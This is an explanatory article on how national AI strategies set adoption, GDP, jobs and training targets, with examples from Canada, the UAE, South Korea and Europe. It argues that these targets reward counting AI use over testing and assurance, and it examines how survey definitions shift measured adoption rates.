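# What adoption targets in national AI strategies reward and what they neglect

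## What adoption targets are and what assurance means

An adoption target is a number that a government sets for the use of artificial intelligence (AI), or for the effects it expects from that use, usually with a date. Canada's government wants AI adoption to rise from just over 12% to 60% by 2034, according to Digital Watch's *Canada launches AI for All national strategy to accelerate adoption*. The United Arab Emirates plans to move half of its government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, as the Dubai Media Office reported in *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. (An AI agent is a system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human intervention.)

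Assurance means testing, auditing, documenting and monitoring an AI system to establish whether it is fit and safe for its use. A government can count only use, count both use and assurance, or count a system as adopted only after someone has checked it. Officials who are accountable for the figure will behave differently in each case.

### The six parts of a target

Suppose the government of an imaginary country announces that half of its small firms will thrive with AI. The announcement contains a level, one half, and nothing else that anyone could check. To turn it into a working target the government has to supply five more things:

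| Part | What the government would have to add |
|---|---|
| Indicator, the quantity it measures | The share of firms with 10 to 49 staff that answer yes when the statistics office asks whether they used AI in the past year |
| Baseline, the indicator's value at the start | 10% in 2026 |
| Level | 50% |
| Date | The end of 2031 |
| Responsible body | The industry ministry, which reports to parliament every year |
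| Consequence of missing it | The ministry publishes an explanation and the treasury reviews the programme's budget |

Without these, the announcement is an aspiration, because nobody could show in 2031 that it had failed. The last two rows are the easiest to leave out, and they determine whether any official has a reason to care if the target is met. They also give officials a reason to improve the number instead of what it is meant to measure, a problem economists call Goodhart's law.

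The baseline matters for more than bookkeeping. New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly among the first users, then fast, then slowly again among the last. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, trace the idea to a 1957 study of hybrid corn in the American Midwest and give the standard formula, in which the share of adopters at time t is

L / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

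Here L is the share of firms that will adopt in the long run, b is the speed of adoption and a sets the curve's position in time. If every small firm in the imaginary country eventually adopts, and adoption on this curve rises from 10% to 50% in five years, it reaches 25% after two and a half years. A minister who assumed a straight line would expect 30% by then and wrongly conclude that the programme was behind.

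The adoption rate is the share of firms, people or public bodies that use a technology, which economists call the extensive margin. The intensive margin is how heavily each adopter uses it. The adoption rate does not measure intensity, so a bakery whose owner drafts letters with a chatbot and a factory that has reorganised production around AI each count as one adopter. Fink and colleagues report that the neat S-curve of adoption often disappears once researchers take intensity into account.

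### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Indicators also differ in how closely they measure what a government ultimately wants. An input measure counts what the government spends. For example, the European Union's Coordinated Plan on AI has an input target of at least €20 billion of combined investment a year by 2030, according to the European Commission's *New OECD-EC Report*. An output measure counts what people or systems produce or do, and an outcome measure counts what changes as a result.

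Examples from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, show how easily outputs and outcomes are confused. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that Iceland's government chatbot addresses 90% of citizens' correspondence. That is an output, and it doesn't show how many of the answers were right. The report also describes Brazil's system for screening public purchases, which analysed nearly 191,000 of them in 2023 and triggered 203 audits. These are outputs too; the outcome would be fraud prevented or money recovered. An adoption rate is also an output measure, because it shows how widely people use AI but not what they gain from it.

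Outputs are popular because they arrive quickly and an office can count them, whereas outcomes take years and have many causes. Half of the 36 countries in the OECD's survey draw on evidence of potential savings when they decide to adopt AI in government, but only ten report measuring its impact afterwards.

### Assurance before and after a system goes live

A benefits agency might want an AI system to sort applications into those it can pay at once and those a caseworker should examine. Assurance begins before the agency buys the system, with an impact assessment, which is a written account of whom the system will affect, how a wrong answer would harm them, which data it uses and which laws apply. In Canada, federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they deploy an automated decision system, and they publish the results. This kind of rule is a gate, meaning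 that it bars deployment until specified checks are complete.

The agency then tests the system by running it on past applications whose correct answers it knows, comparing error rates between groups of applicants, and trying odd or incomplete cases. If a company supplies the system, the agency needs a contract that allows these tests. The OECD warns that without good procurement guidance, contracts may neglect auditing and monitoring. Accuracy on typical cases is also too narrow a test. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* describes how Norway automated its child benefit. Most parents received the money without applying, but others still had to apply by hand, and that burden fell disproportionately on people with low incomes. A check of the automatic payments alone would have missed this.

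Then the agency decides where a person reviews the output. Human review is weaker than it sounds because people tend to accept a machine's recommendation as neutral, which researchers call automation bias. Incentives can also discourage caseworkers from disagreeing. A caseworker who overrules the system and turns out to be wrong looks doubly responsible, and some governments have built systems that require officials to justify in writing any departure from the advice. Review protects applicants only if the caseworker has the time, information and standing to disagree.

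After launch, staff and applicants need somewhere to report errors, and someone has to investigate them. Only 8 of the 36 countries in the OECD's 2025 survey have mechanisms for citizens' feedback or complaints about government AI. Press coverage is a poor substitute because journalists are unlikely to notice errors such as one family's wrongly delayed payment. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which draws on news reports, listed 14,981 incidents and hazards by April 2025, a quarter of them in government, security and defence.

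Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs. If parliament changes the benefit rules, applications may start to look different from the ones in the tests, and accuracy can fall even though nobody has touched the software. Engineers call this drift. Regular measurements catch it, and a periodic audit checks whether the agency is still doing what it promised in its impact assessment.

These practices are much less common than AI itself. Of the 36 countries, 35 use AI in at least one area of government, while 14 require a risk assessment before deployment, 12 have internal review committees and 11 conduct audits afterwards. The figures describe 2023 and 2024 and exclude Germany and the United States. Many governments were developing such measures at the time, partly to comply with the EU's AI Act. Not every use needs every check. OECD's *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking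 trustworthy AI* recommends scaling safeguards to risk. A tool that summarises meetings needs lighter safeguards than one that decides who gets paid.

### Safety capacity and AI safety institutes

A country's safety capacity is the staff, money, facilities, skills and legal powers it has for assurance and for responding to AI incidents. Spain, for instance, has a dedicated agency, AESIA, to supervise AI in public and private bodies. Training and support for officials are patchier. According to the OECD, 32 of the 36 countries train public servants in AI, but only 13 offer training on using it in public services, and 21 give central support to officials who buy AI systems.

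Many governments have also founded an AI safety institute (Britain's has "security" in its name), a public body that evaluates AI models and studies their risks. Its researchers might test whether a new model gives useful help to someone planning a cyberattack, or how easily users can get round its safeguards, and they advise the rest of government on what they find. Digital Watch reported that Canada plans to expand its institute under the same strategy that contains the 60% target. Such an institute adds to national safety capacity but doesn't replace the benefits agency's own checks, because an evaluation of a general-purpose model cannot establish whether a product built on it sorts Norwegian or Canadian claims correctly.

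### From research strategies to adoption strategies

The first national AI strategies had little to do with how many firms used AI. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) draws on earlier comparisons to describe three waves. The first began in 2017 with plans from Canada and China that stressed scientific leadership and industrial competitiveness. From 2018 to 2020, governments added ethics, workforce training and public services, and since 2021 they have paid more attention to risk management and implementation. More than 60 countries had published a strategy by 2025.

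AI use has since become more central to national strategies. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the Government of Canada writes that prosperity belongs to nations that can "adopt, build, and govern AI", putting adoption first. The European Commission (2026) has worked with the OECD on reports to follow up its Apply AI Strategy, a plan to spread AI through industry and the public sector. But the shift is incomplete. In *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them*, Kerry and Mishra (2026) argue that AI is "a capability to deploy" and complain that many plans still lean on research, education and computing power and say too little about particular industries.

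### The case for spreading AI quickly

Governments have a serious argument for counting AI use. Most countries will never build a leading AI model, and economic history suggests that they can prosper without one if they make good use of models built elsewhere. Comin and Hobijn (2010) fitted a growth model to two centuries of data on 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head.

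Comin and Mestieri (2018) found in *If Technology Has Arrived* that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they use them. Arrival dates explain a significant part of the divergence in incomes in the nineteenth century, and intensity of use explains the divergence in the twentieth. Western countries were on average 90% richer than the rest two hundred years ago and 750% richer by 2000, according to Comin (2014) in *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence*. Fink and colleagues studied 31 technologies in 139 countries and found that the average adoption delay fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000. Developing economies still use technologies about half as intensively as advanced economies do, although the gap shows signs of narrowing for the newest technologies.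 Similarly, Ding (2024) argues in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* that analysts who judge China's rise by its inventions should give more weight to its capacity to spread them.

For AI itself the best numbers come from Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, a study by economists at the OECD and Harvard. For each industry in each country they multiply three quantities:

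productivity gain over ten years = gain per task × share of tasks that AI can speed up × rise in the adoption rate

They set the gain per task at 30%, based on experiments with workers. The share of tasks depends on a country's mix of industries, which changes slowly, so policy can most readily change adoption. The economists then feed the results into a model of world trade. In their central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in real income per head, depending on the country.

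The economists tested whether a country could wait and benefit from cheaper imports from those that adopt AI. They held adoption at zero in one country at a time while all the others went ahead. The median OECD country then gained only about 0.03 points a year, because its own producers lost sales to more productive rivals at home and abroad, which nearly cancelled the benefit of cheaper imports. In a separate calculation, they gave every country the American adoption rate, and labour productivity growth from AI in the countries that gain least rose from about 0.1 points a year to about 0.7.

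Delay has drawbacks inside government too. The OECD lists "risks of inaction" alongside ethical and operational risks: missed savings, worse services, and a widening gap between what companies and public bodies can do. Officials who fall behind in using AI may also fall behind in regulating it, so adoption is partly a way to build safety capacity. The OECD adds that governments have focused too much on preventing harm and may be deterring low-risk uses with large benefits.

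This evidence strongly supports using AI widely and well, but gives weaker support to any particular percentage. Filippucci and colleagues offer scenarios rather than forecasts, and they model the use of AI in core business functions, a stricter standard than any use at all. They assign the same average gain to each new adopter in an industry, and their formula has no term for systems that fail or do harm. Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026), in *Digital technology diffusion in the age*, find that firms with advanced technologies tend to be more productive, but that skills and earlier digitalisation explain part of the advantage, particularly for AI. A subsidy that persuades an unprepared firm to buy a chatbot subscription would immediately raise the adoption rate but might do little for the firm's output. Comin advised poorer countries to invest in the knowledge that lets firms adapt imported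 technology, which a count of adopters does not measure.

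## Targets for economic value, jobs and trained workers

Governments often put a monetary value on what they hope to gain from AI. Canada's government expects AI to raise gross domestic product (GDP), the total value a country produces, by 3%. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has written of up to AED 335 billion in extra growth. Economists calculate these figures in advance rather than measuring them as outcomes, and no statistics office can later look up a number to check them.

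### How economists arrive at a percentage of GDP

Suppose the imaginary country that wants half of its small firms to use AI produces 1,000 billion crowns a year. An economist who has to estimate what AI will add begins with an adoption path, and assumes that the adoption rate across the whole economy will climb from 10% to 50% in ten years. Then comes the productivity gain. The economist supposes that AI makes workers 30% more productive at the tasks it suits, and that these tasks make up a quarter of all work. With the formula that Filippucci and colleagues use, the gain in the tenth year is

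0.30 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.03

or 3% of output.

The economist also needs a model that turns gains inside firms into national output. The simplest one assumes that every hour saved goes into equally valuable work. More elaborate models allow for falling prices and changing wages, and some include time workers spend unemployed between jobs. Finally, the economist needs a reference path, which is a forecast of GDP without any further spread of AI. The gain is the difference between this forecast and the one with further spread. Nobody ever observes the reference path, because only one version of the decade will happen.

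The government can announce this one result in several ways. It can say that output in the tenth year is 3%, or 30 billion crowns, above the reference path, or that growth is about 0.3 percentage points a year higher. The most striking figure is the extra output over all ten years, which comes to 165 billion crowns if the gain builds up in equal steps.

The assumed adoption path deserves the most suspicion because it is also what the government is trying to change. If adoption reaches only 30%, the gain halves to 1.5%. The consultancy Deloitte modelled slow and fast adoption for Scale AI, a federally funded Canadian industry group. *Widespread adoption of AI could significantly boost Canada's GDP and productivity* (Lowey, 2025) reports that generative AI would bring finance, manufacturing and retail a cumulative C$18 billion over five years with slow adoption and C$33 billion with fast adoption.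 A value target based on the fast path is therefore largely an adoption target expressed in money, and can't also be used as evidence that fast adoption will happen.

### AI companies and everyone else

"AI's contribution to GDP" can mean the value added by the AI industry or the extra output that mines, banks, hospitals and other users get from AI. The industry's value added is what AI companies earn from sales minus what they spend on supplies from other firms. Kerry and Mishra argue that AI is not a standalone sector and creates value only inside other industries, so on their view the users' output matters more.

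Forecasts of market size add to the confusion because market size measures total sales. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence in the UAE* (2025) forecasts that the country's AI market will grow from US$3.5 billion in 2023–24 to US$46 billion in 2030. In its summary, Middle East AI News' *UAE AI market to reach $46.33 billion by 2030* also gives a forecast that AI will contribute US$100 billion to GDP in the same year. Both forecasts could be right, because users may gain more from a product than they pay for it.

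The national accounts don't show how much AI contributes to GDP. Statistics Canada's *Gross domestic product by income account* divides GDP into wages, profits, the income of the self-employed, and taxes less subsidies. Tables by industry come closer, but statisticians classify each firm by its main activity. They put AI developers under software, computer services or research, and a bank that builds its own fraud detector under finance. The Government of Canada can therefore give a GDP figure of over C$140 billion for the digital sector as a whole, but for AI it counts jobs (150,000) and firms (3,500) instead.

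Measuring the users' extra output is harder still. If a mine produces 5% more ore after it installs an AI system, the accounts record the extra ore but not what caused the increase. Some benefits hardly appear in the accounts at all. Canada's strategy describes CHARTWatch, a system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto that warns staff when a patient is about to deteriorate. Unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26% after the hospital switched it on. Statisticians largely value free public services by their cost, so the fall in deaths may add nothing to measured GDP.

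### Estimates from the Gulf and South Korea

The AED 335 billion figure in the UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031* is the government's own upper-limit estimate. Officials used the national accounts for each industry to calculate how much output would rise if the industry automated everything that the technology of the time allowed, and arrived at 26%. They assumed complete adoption instead of projecting how adoption would grow, and the calculation has no date, although the minister's foreword connects it to the country's ambitions for 2031.

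The strategy also cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI will contribute AED 353 billion, or 13.6% of GDP, by 2030. A note in the strategy warns that the likeness to the officials' estimate is "almost a coincidence", because PwC worked from average annual growth due to automation and the officials from specific technologies. The two estimates also imply different sizes of economy. Dividing each sum by its share of GDP gives about AED 1.3 trillion for the officials' estimate and AED 2.6 trillion for PwC's, presumably because PwC measured against the larger economy it expected in 2030.

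Officials used their estimate to help choose priority sectors. An expected gain of AED 91 billion in resources and utilities supported the choice of energy, and AED 19 billion supported logistics. The total can be badly wrong and still be useful for this purpose, as long as the industries are ranked in roughly the right order. The case for tourism was weaker even by that standard, because the AED 136 billion cited for it covered all services and trade.

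PwC's *US$320 billion by 2030?* (2018) made similar forecasts for the UAE's neighbours. It expected AI to contribute 12.4% of Saudi Arabia's GDP in 2030, or US$135 billion, and 7.7% of Egypt's, from a first wave of largely known technologies. It expected the whole region to receive 2% of the world's gains. PwC, a consultancy, made these forecasts four years before ChatGPT, but they are still cited. Khaleej Times' *AI expected to contribute over $96 billion to the UAE's GDP* (2025) repeats the 13.6% forecast for the UAE with the date moved to 2031. Less than a month after that article, PwC's *Strategic AI adoption and climate resilience could add US$232 billion* (2025) presented a new scenario in which AI raises the Middle East's GDP by up to 8.3% over the next decade, provided that adoption is widespread, responsible and focused on productivity. The regional figure isn't directly comparable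 with the national ones, but it is well below the old forecasts for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, even though it allows five more years. Another consultancy, Accenture, expected AI to add US$182 billion to the UAE's economy by 2035, according to The National's *Artificial intelligence to add $182 billion to UAE's economy by 2035*.

Accounts differ on what a more recent UAE figure measures. Smart City Korea's *The UAE secures future growth engines with its national AI strategy* (2025) puts AI and digital industries together at about 12% of non-oil GDP, rising to 20% by 2030. Rasheed, in *UAE puts AI at the core of future economy*, attributes up to 20% of non-oil GDP to AI alone by 2031, and the headline omits "non-oil". Statisticians could at least define and measure the first version, which is the size of a group of industries. But a government could raise that share by classifying more firms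 as digital, and it would also rise if the rest of the non-oil economy shrank.

South Korea's best-known estimate has a different weakness. In 2024 the science ministry and the consultancy Bain calculated that successful adoption across the economy would be worth 310 trillion won a year by 2026. Smart City Korea's *Government launches 'AI Strategy Highest Level Council'* breaks this down into 123 trillion won of additional annual sales, mostly from new products, and 185 trillion won of lower costs. The total doesn't measure a gain in GDP, because sales include the cost of supplies, a new product may take customers from an old one, and one firm's saving may be a supplier's lost order or a worker's lost wage.

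The ministry was more careful in estimating growth. It used only the sales, and said that if they became GDP, the economy would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year. Spread over three years, 123 trillion won of sales is 41 trillion won a year, which is 1.8% of about 2,280 trillion won. That is close to the actual size of Korea's economy at the time, so the ministry seems to have counted every won of sales as a won of GDP. The target year, 2026, is almost over, and Korea's accounts will show what the country produced that year, but not how much less it would have produced without AI.

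### Canada's C$200 billion

Canada's strategy lists a 3% increase in GDP and "nearly $200 billion" in the same line, without giving a date or method. If both numbers described a single year, GDP would have to be about C$6.7 trillion. Statistics Canada put annual output at C$3.33 trillion in the first quarter of 2026 and C$3.44 trillion in the second, so 3% is only about C$100 billion. Growth can't explain the difference, because the economy would have to grow nearly 15% a year to double by 2031.

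The larger number is a total over several years: Hemmadi and Osman (2026) report in *Canada's new AI strategy sets lofty goals for adoption and growth* that the government expects almost C$200 billion "cumulatively by 2031". The 3% is then presumably how far GDP will be above its reference path at the end of that period.

Even so, the two are consistent only if most of the gain comes late. With equal steps over five years, the extra output would be 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0% of GDP, which adds up to 9% of a year's output, or C$300 billion. A total of C$200 billion would require gains closer to 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.5 and 3.0%. An S-shaped adoption curve could produce such a path. A different choice of prices could also explain the smaller total. *The Economic Impact of Public Investment and Growing Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Vector Institute, one of Canada's three national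 AI institutes, uses 2017 prices, which make every total smaller. The strategy has no yearly figures that would show which explanation is right.

It does include a second number that appears to support the first. The government cites estimates, without naming their source, that generative AI alone would add C$187 billion *annually* by 2030. That would be more than 5% of GDP, and nearly twice what the government expects from the whole strategy. Deloitte's estimate for generative AI was up to C$78 billion by 2030. The Business Development Bank of Canada, which lends to firms that want to adopt AI, estimated that small and medium-sized firms without generative tools were forgoing about C$150 billion of GDP.

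It is also unclear how much of the 3% the strategy itself would cause. The government cites a forecast that AI will raise labour productivity by 0.3 to 1.1% a year "even before the Strategy's impacts". Over five years that compounds to between 1.5 and 5.6%, so Canada could gain its 3% even if the strategy achieved nothing. The Vector Institute handles this better in the notes to its study. It separates net gains that would not have happened without AI from gross effects, which include money and workers that might otherwise have supported other industries.

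The result will not be visible in the raw data either. Canada's GDP in current prices rose by 3.3% in the second quarter of 2026 alone, so economists would need another model to separate a 3% effect spread over five years from changes in oil prices, inflation and immigration. The Prime Minister nevertheless announced that the strategy "targets" an additional C$200 billion, although the strategy itself promises only to "support the unlocking" of the gain. The announcement turned a projection into a target without adding an indicator or making any body accountable for missing it.

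### Jobs created and jobs lost

The same announcement promises 250,000 jobs over five years. The strategy's list of outcomes says the government will "help create up to" that many, while its chapter on skills projects "over" that many, so the figure is a maximum in one place and a minimum in the other. The list refers to new jobs "through the adoption of AI" and the chapter to "AI-relevant" jobs, but neither phrase is defined. If a shop hires another cashier because its AI-written advertising works well, that job belongs in the first group but probably not the second.

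CP24's *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* (2026) reports that the government used a "high adoption scenario", according to an official. In January, Signal49 Research, formerly the Conference Board of Canada, had warned that 550,000 jobs might disappear by 2030 in a first phase, as firms reorganised around AI and automation. Officials neither accepted nor disputed this, and said they would monitor displacement. Global News reported that journalists at the technical briefing repeatedly asked for the government's own estimate of job losses and got no answer.

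So 250,000 is a gross figure that counts jobs created but not jobs lost. Subtracting one number from the other would be a mistake, because they come from different models and Signal49 was describing an early phase. But the government's own GDP figure gives some indication of the net effect. GDP is total hours worked multiplied by output per hour, and the government attributes its 3% to labour productivity, which is output per hour. If the whole gain comes from there, total hours don't change, and if hours per worker also stay the same, the new jobs replace about as many old ones. That could still be a good result, since the new jobs may pay better. But hundreds of thousands of people would have to change jobs, and a target that counts only new jobs leaves them out.

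Canada's other jobs figure, 90,000 "jobs and work placement opportunities" for young people, is more concrete. The government assigns 45,000 to the Student Work Placement Program and Canada Summer Jobs, 35,000 to other schemes such as Skills for Success, and 10,000 to programmes run by Mitacs, a research and training organisation. This is the easiest of Canada's numbers to verify, because officials can count placements from their own records. Melissa Lantsman, the deputy leader of the opposition Conservatives, said her party didn't believe the figure, and pointed out that Canada had lost more than 112,000 jobs since January.

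The two largest schemes in the plan, however, offer short-term work by design, which is hard to compare with a permanent job. Both schemes also existed before the strategy, so a student who would have spent the summer in a museum's archive anyway could count towards the 90,000 if the museum added work with a chatbot to the job description. To show that the strategy had created opportunities, the government would need to publish how many placements these schemes funded before it, and how many students were in AI-related work a year after their placements.

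### What counts as trained

Canada plans for AI literacy content to "reach" 1 million students who are starting post-secondary education. This is a low bar, since a university could reach its whole first year with one email. A stricter target would count only students who finish a course or, stricter still, pass a test. The strategy does not specify which of these measures applies or how long the course would be. CP24 nevertheless summarised the plan as a government pledge to "train" the million students.

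The intended content of the literacy programmes is better than the indicator used to measure them. The government wants the programmes to teach people to judge AI's outputs and to recognise bias, misinformation, privacy risks and unsafe uses. These skills are the beginnings of assurance at the level of an ordinary user. But a student who can spot a fabricated reference would count the same towards the total as one who only clicked through the slides. The government separately promises every post-secondary student access to an AI agent, so many will have the tool whether or not they have learned to check it.

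The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), another of the three national institutes, already trains 125,000 students a year, and at that rate it would take eight years to reach a million on its own. Amii has also reached over 1,000 schoolteachers, and the government credits this with supporting AI literacy for more than 60,000 pupils, about 60 per teacher. Counting the pupils makes the programme look much larger, but whether they learned anything depends on what each teacher did afterwards. For more specialised training, Amii received C$9 million to teach nearly 5,000 energy workers, or about C$1,800 each. Training a million people at that price would cost C$1.8 billion, more than the strategy commits to any single programme. With a target of a million, the training therefore almost has to be short and general.

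Britain's goal of AI training for 10 million workers involves the same trade-off on a larger scale. A government that can pay for 10 million hours of teaching could give 10 million people an hour each, or 250,000 people a full working week. The first option would count forty times as many people towards the goal. An hour may be enough to show office workers what a chatbot can do and to warn them against pasting in customers' records. It won't teach a benefits caseworker to recognise when a sorting system has begun to fail.

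Dubai's three-year "One Million Prompters" programme counts people trained to write instructions for an AI model. Gulf News' *UAE AI ambitions* describes it as a flagship of the UAE's investment in skills. Checking the model's output is a separate skill that often requires knowledge of the subject, such as accounting or medicine, which a course on prompting cannot supply.

An international survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which Canada's strategy cites, could serve as a baseline for a more informative measure. It found that 24% of Canadians had received any AI training and that less than half believed they could use AI tools effectively. Repeating the survey would show whether training had spread beyond the people who signed up for government courses. It would still measure confidence instead of competence, and a bad course can make people more confident without making them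 more competent. Testing whether learners can find known errors in AI answers, before the course and again some months later, would measure what the government hopes to teach.

None of these training figures covers specialists whose job is to test AI. Canada's strategy does set a number for research chairs, which it promises to increase from 130 to nearly 200. It also promises C$50 million for the AI safety institute, a certification scheme for trustworthy products, support for an AI quality assurance industry, and fellows who will help departments procure and evaluate systems, but it sets no number of evaluators, auditors or inspectors for any of these. Canada could therefore meet all its workforce targets and still have too few people to run the certification scheme. Japan at least treats AI governance professionals as a category of worker.

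### What the numbers reward

Targets for economic value rely on forecasts, which a ministry can raise by assuming faster adoption or counting more years, whether or not any AI system works. Measuring AI's actual effect on GDP should reward careful testing, because the measure would deduct the output lost when a system misprices insurance or halts a production line. A jobs target gives officials a reason to record hires but not to look for dismissals, a placement target favours relabelling, and a training target favours short courses. These incentives are deduced from how governments define the targets. Canada's targets are only six months old, so there has been little time to see whether officials respond to the incentives.

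Many people in government would reply that nobody takes such figures literally. They would say the figures are meant to persuade a finance ministry to pay and the public to take notice, and that officials won't distort anything to reach C$200 billion if their careers don't depend on it. This is partly right. In *Executing AI for All*, a memo for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, Naglie (2026) argues that the announcement won't decide whether the strategy raises Canada's productive capability or "settles into subsidy". Even firmer obligations can have little force. Hemmadi and Osman note that an earlier federal programme required departments to spend money with innovative firms, and that the government gutted it in February 2024 after departments consistently fell short. Officials who publish a number also invite awkward questions, as those who promised 250,000 jobs found at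 their own briefing.

But if the figures exist to win budgets, it matters which spending governments can justify with them. Canada is adding C$700 million for firms' computing power and C$500 million for regional adoption programmes, compared with C$50 million for the safety institute. The government can support the first two with a forecast of what adoption is worth. It argues that safety makes faster adoption possible, and calls trust the "north star" of the strategy, but it has put no dollar value on the failures that better testing would prevent.

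## Targets for how many firms and people use AI

A statistics office can measure an adoption rate again when the target falls due, but nobody can do this with a forecast of AI's effect on GDP. The office must first decide whom to survey, what counts as AI, what counts as use, and what period to cover. A survey limited to firms with ten or more staff leaves out most firms, because most are smaller. A firm whose owner drafts emails with a chatbot counts as a user under some definitions but not others. A firm that tried a tool in June and gave it up in July still counts as a user months later if the question covers the past twelve months, but not if it covers the past two weeks.

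The office can also count every firm once or weight firms by how many people they employ. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of US firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment.

### What statisticians ask

The questionnaire for Statistics Canada's *Canadian Survey on Business Conditions, third quarter of 2026* (2026) asks whether a business plans to use AI "in producing goods or delivering services" over the next 12 months, with machine learning, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. A business that answers yes then selects the types it plans to use from a list of 17, which includes biometrics and large language models such as ChatGPT. The adoption rate comes from the matching question about the previous 12 months.

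The US Census Bureau asks businesses only about their AI use in the previous two weeks. Until October 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", a phrase meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). In November 2025 it changed the phrase to "any of its business functions". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, reports that because of an executive order, the bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" since 19 October 2026, with a reminder that this used to be called AI.

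Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, coordinates a survey of firms in 32 countries. Firms see a list of eight technologies, including machine learning, speech recognition, image recognition and language generation, and report whether they use any of them for any business purpose.

| | Statistics Canada | US Census Bureau | Eurostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Businesses with employees | Businesses with employees | Firms with ten or more staff |
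| What counts as AI | Three examples, then a list of types | A few examples | Any of eight listed technologies |
| What counts as use | Producing goods or delivering services | Any business function | Any business purpose |
| Period | Last 12 months | Last two weeks | Time of the survey |
| Latest result | 19.2% (spring 2026) | 24.6% (early autumn 2026) | 20% (2025) |

The American figure comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the bureau's data. The figure predates the change to "Super Intelligence". The three similar results don't show that firms in the three places use AI about equally.

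The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the measured American adoption rate jumped from about 10% to 17% when the survey question was reworded in 2025, with no matching surge in use. In Europe, where firms also report what they use AI for, only about 21% of adopters use it in production, while 35% use it in marketing and sales. Across European countries, the adoption rate for any purpose is on average five times the rate for production. The Fed's economists used this relationship to predict that about 34% of American firms would report some use of AI, twice what the reworded question found. They suspect that a list of eight technologies reminds respondents of uses that a general question misses.

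Surveys of individuals give different results from surveys of firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, while 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. One possible reason is that employees can use a chatbot without telling the manager who fills in the firm's questionnaire. In Europe, 32.7% of people aged 16 to 74 used generative AI in 2025, according to Eurostat data cited in *UN Handbook on Household Surveys, World Bank Conference on Survey Measurement* (2026). That figure includes private use, so it isn't comparable with the 41% of Americans who reported using it for work.

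Payment records give an even higher figure for firms. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026, when the Census Bureau's rate was about a quarter. The payment data appear to come from Ramp, a corporate card issuer whose customers are not a random sample of American firms.

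### Canada's 60%

Canada's strategy gives the baseline for its 2034 target as "12% today", but that figure was already out of date when the strategy came out. It matches the 12.2% that Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025) reports for the second quarter of 2025. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) reports a rate of 19.2% a year later. Only 14.5% of businesses had planned to use AI by mid-2026, so the rise was larger than they had expected.

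If adoption keeps rising by 7 percentage points a year, it will pass 60% in early 2032, two years ahead of the target. As with the GDP figure, much of this increase might happen without the strategy.

But the straight line may be too optimistic. In the 2026 survey, 40% of businesses said that AI was not relevant to them, so Canada could reach its target only if all of the remaining 60% adopted AI or some of the 40% changed their minds. If none did, L in the S-curve formula would be 60%, which the curve would approach but never reach. Some will surely change their minds as the tools improve and competitors adopt them. The government treats their doubts as a "translation problem" that practical examples from each industry can solve.

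A wider definition of AI use would make Canada's target easier to meet. The baseline counts businesses that use AI to produce goods or deliver services, while the Government of Canada writes that by 2034, 60% "will have adopted AI tools". A restaurant that writes its menus with a chatbot has adopted an AI tool, but its manager could reasonably answer no to the survey question. If Statistics Canada widened its question as the Census Bureau did, and the result rose in the same proportion, the measured share would go from 19.2% to about 33%. That would close a third of the gap to 60% without any firm changing what it does. Counting every firm that has tried a tool would bring Canada closer still, because nearly half of the owners of small and medium-sized firms have experimented with generative AI.

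Canadian statisticians plan, for good reasons, to change how they measure firms' use of AI. Nothing suggests that they would change a question to please a minister. A new programme called TechStat will publish the statistics from 2027. If the government judges its target by the new series, it will need to recalculate the baseline. Otherwise, part of the reported progress will come from the change in questionnaire.

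The strategy's international comparison has a similar weakness. It compares an adoption rate of about 8% among small and medium-sized Canadian firms with 26% in Germany and 18% in France. The Business Council of Alberta attributes an 8% figure to a 2023 survey of Canadian firms with ten or more employees, while the European figures match Eurostat's for 2025. If these are the sources, the strategy compares Canada in 2023 with Europe in 2025. The EU average in 2023 was also 8%.

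### South Korea's two baselines

South Korea's government wants 40% of manufacturers to use AI by 2030, up from 5%. It plans to raise the number of "AI factory" pilot plants from 26 to 500, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Targeting 40% of Manufacturing Companies to Adopt AI by 2030*. The budget for smart factories rises by 85% in a year to 436.6 billion won, and manufacturers can get loans, insurance and tax relief.

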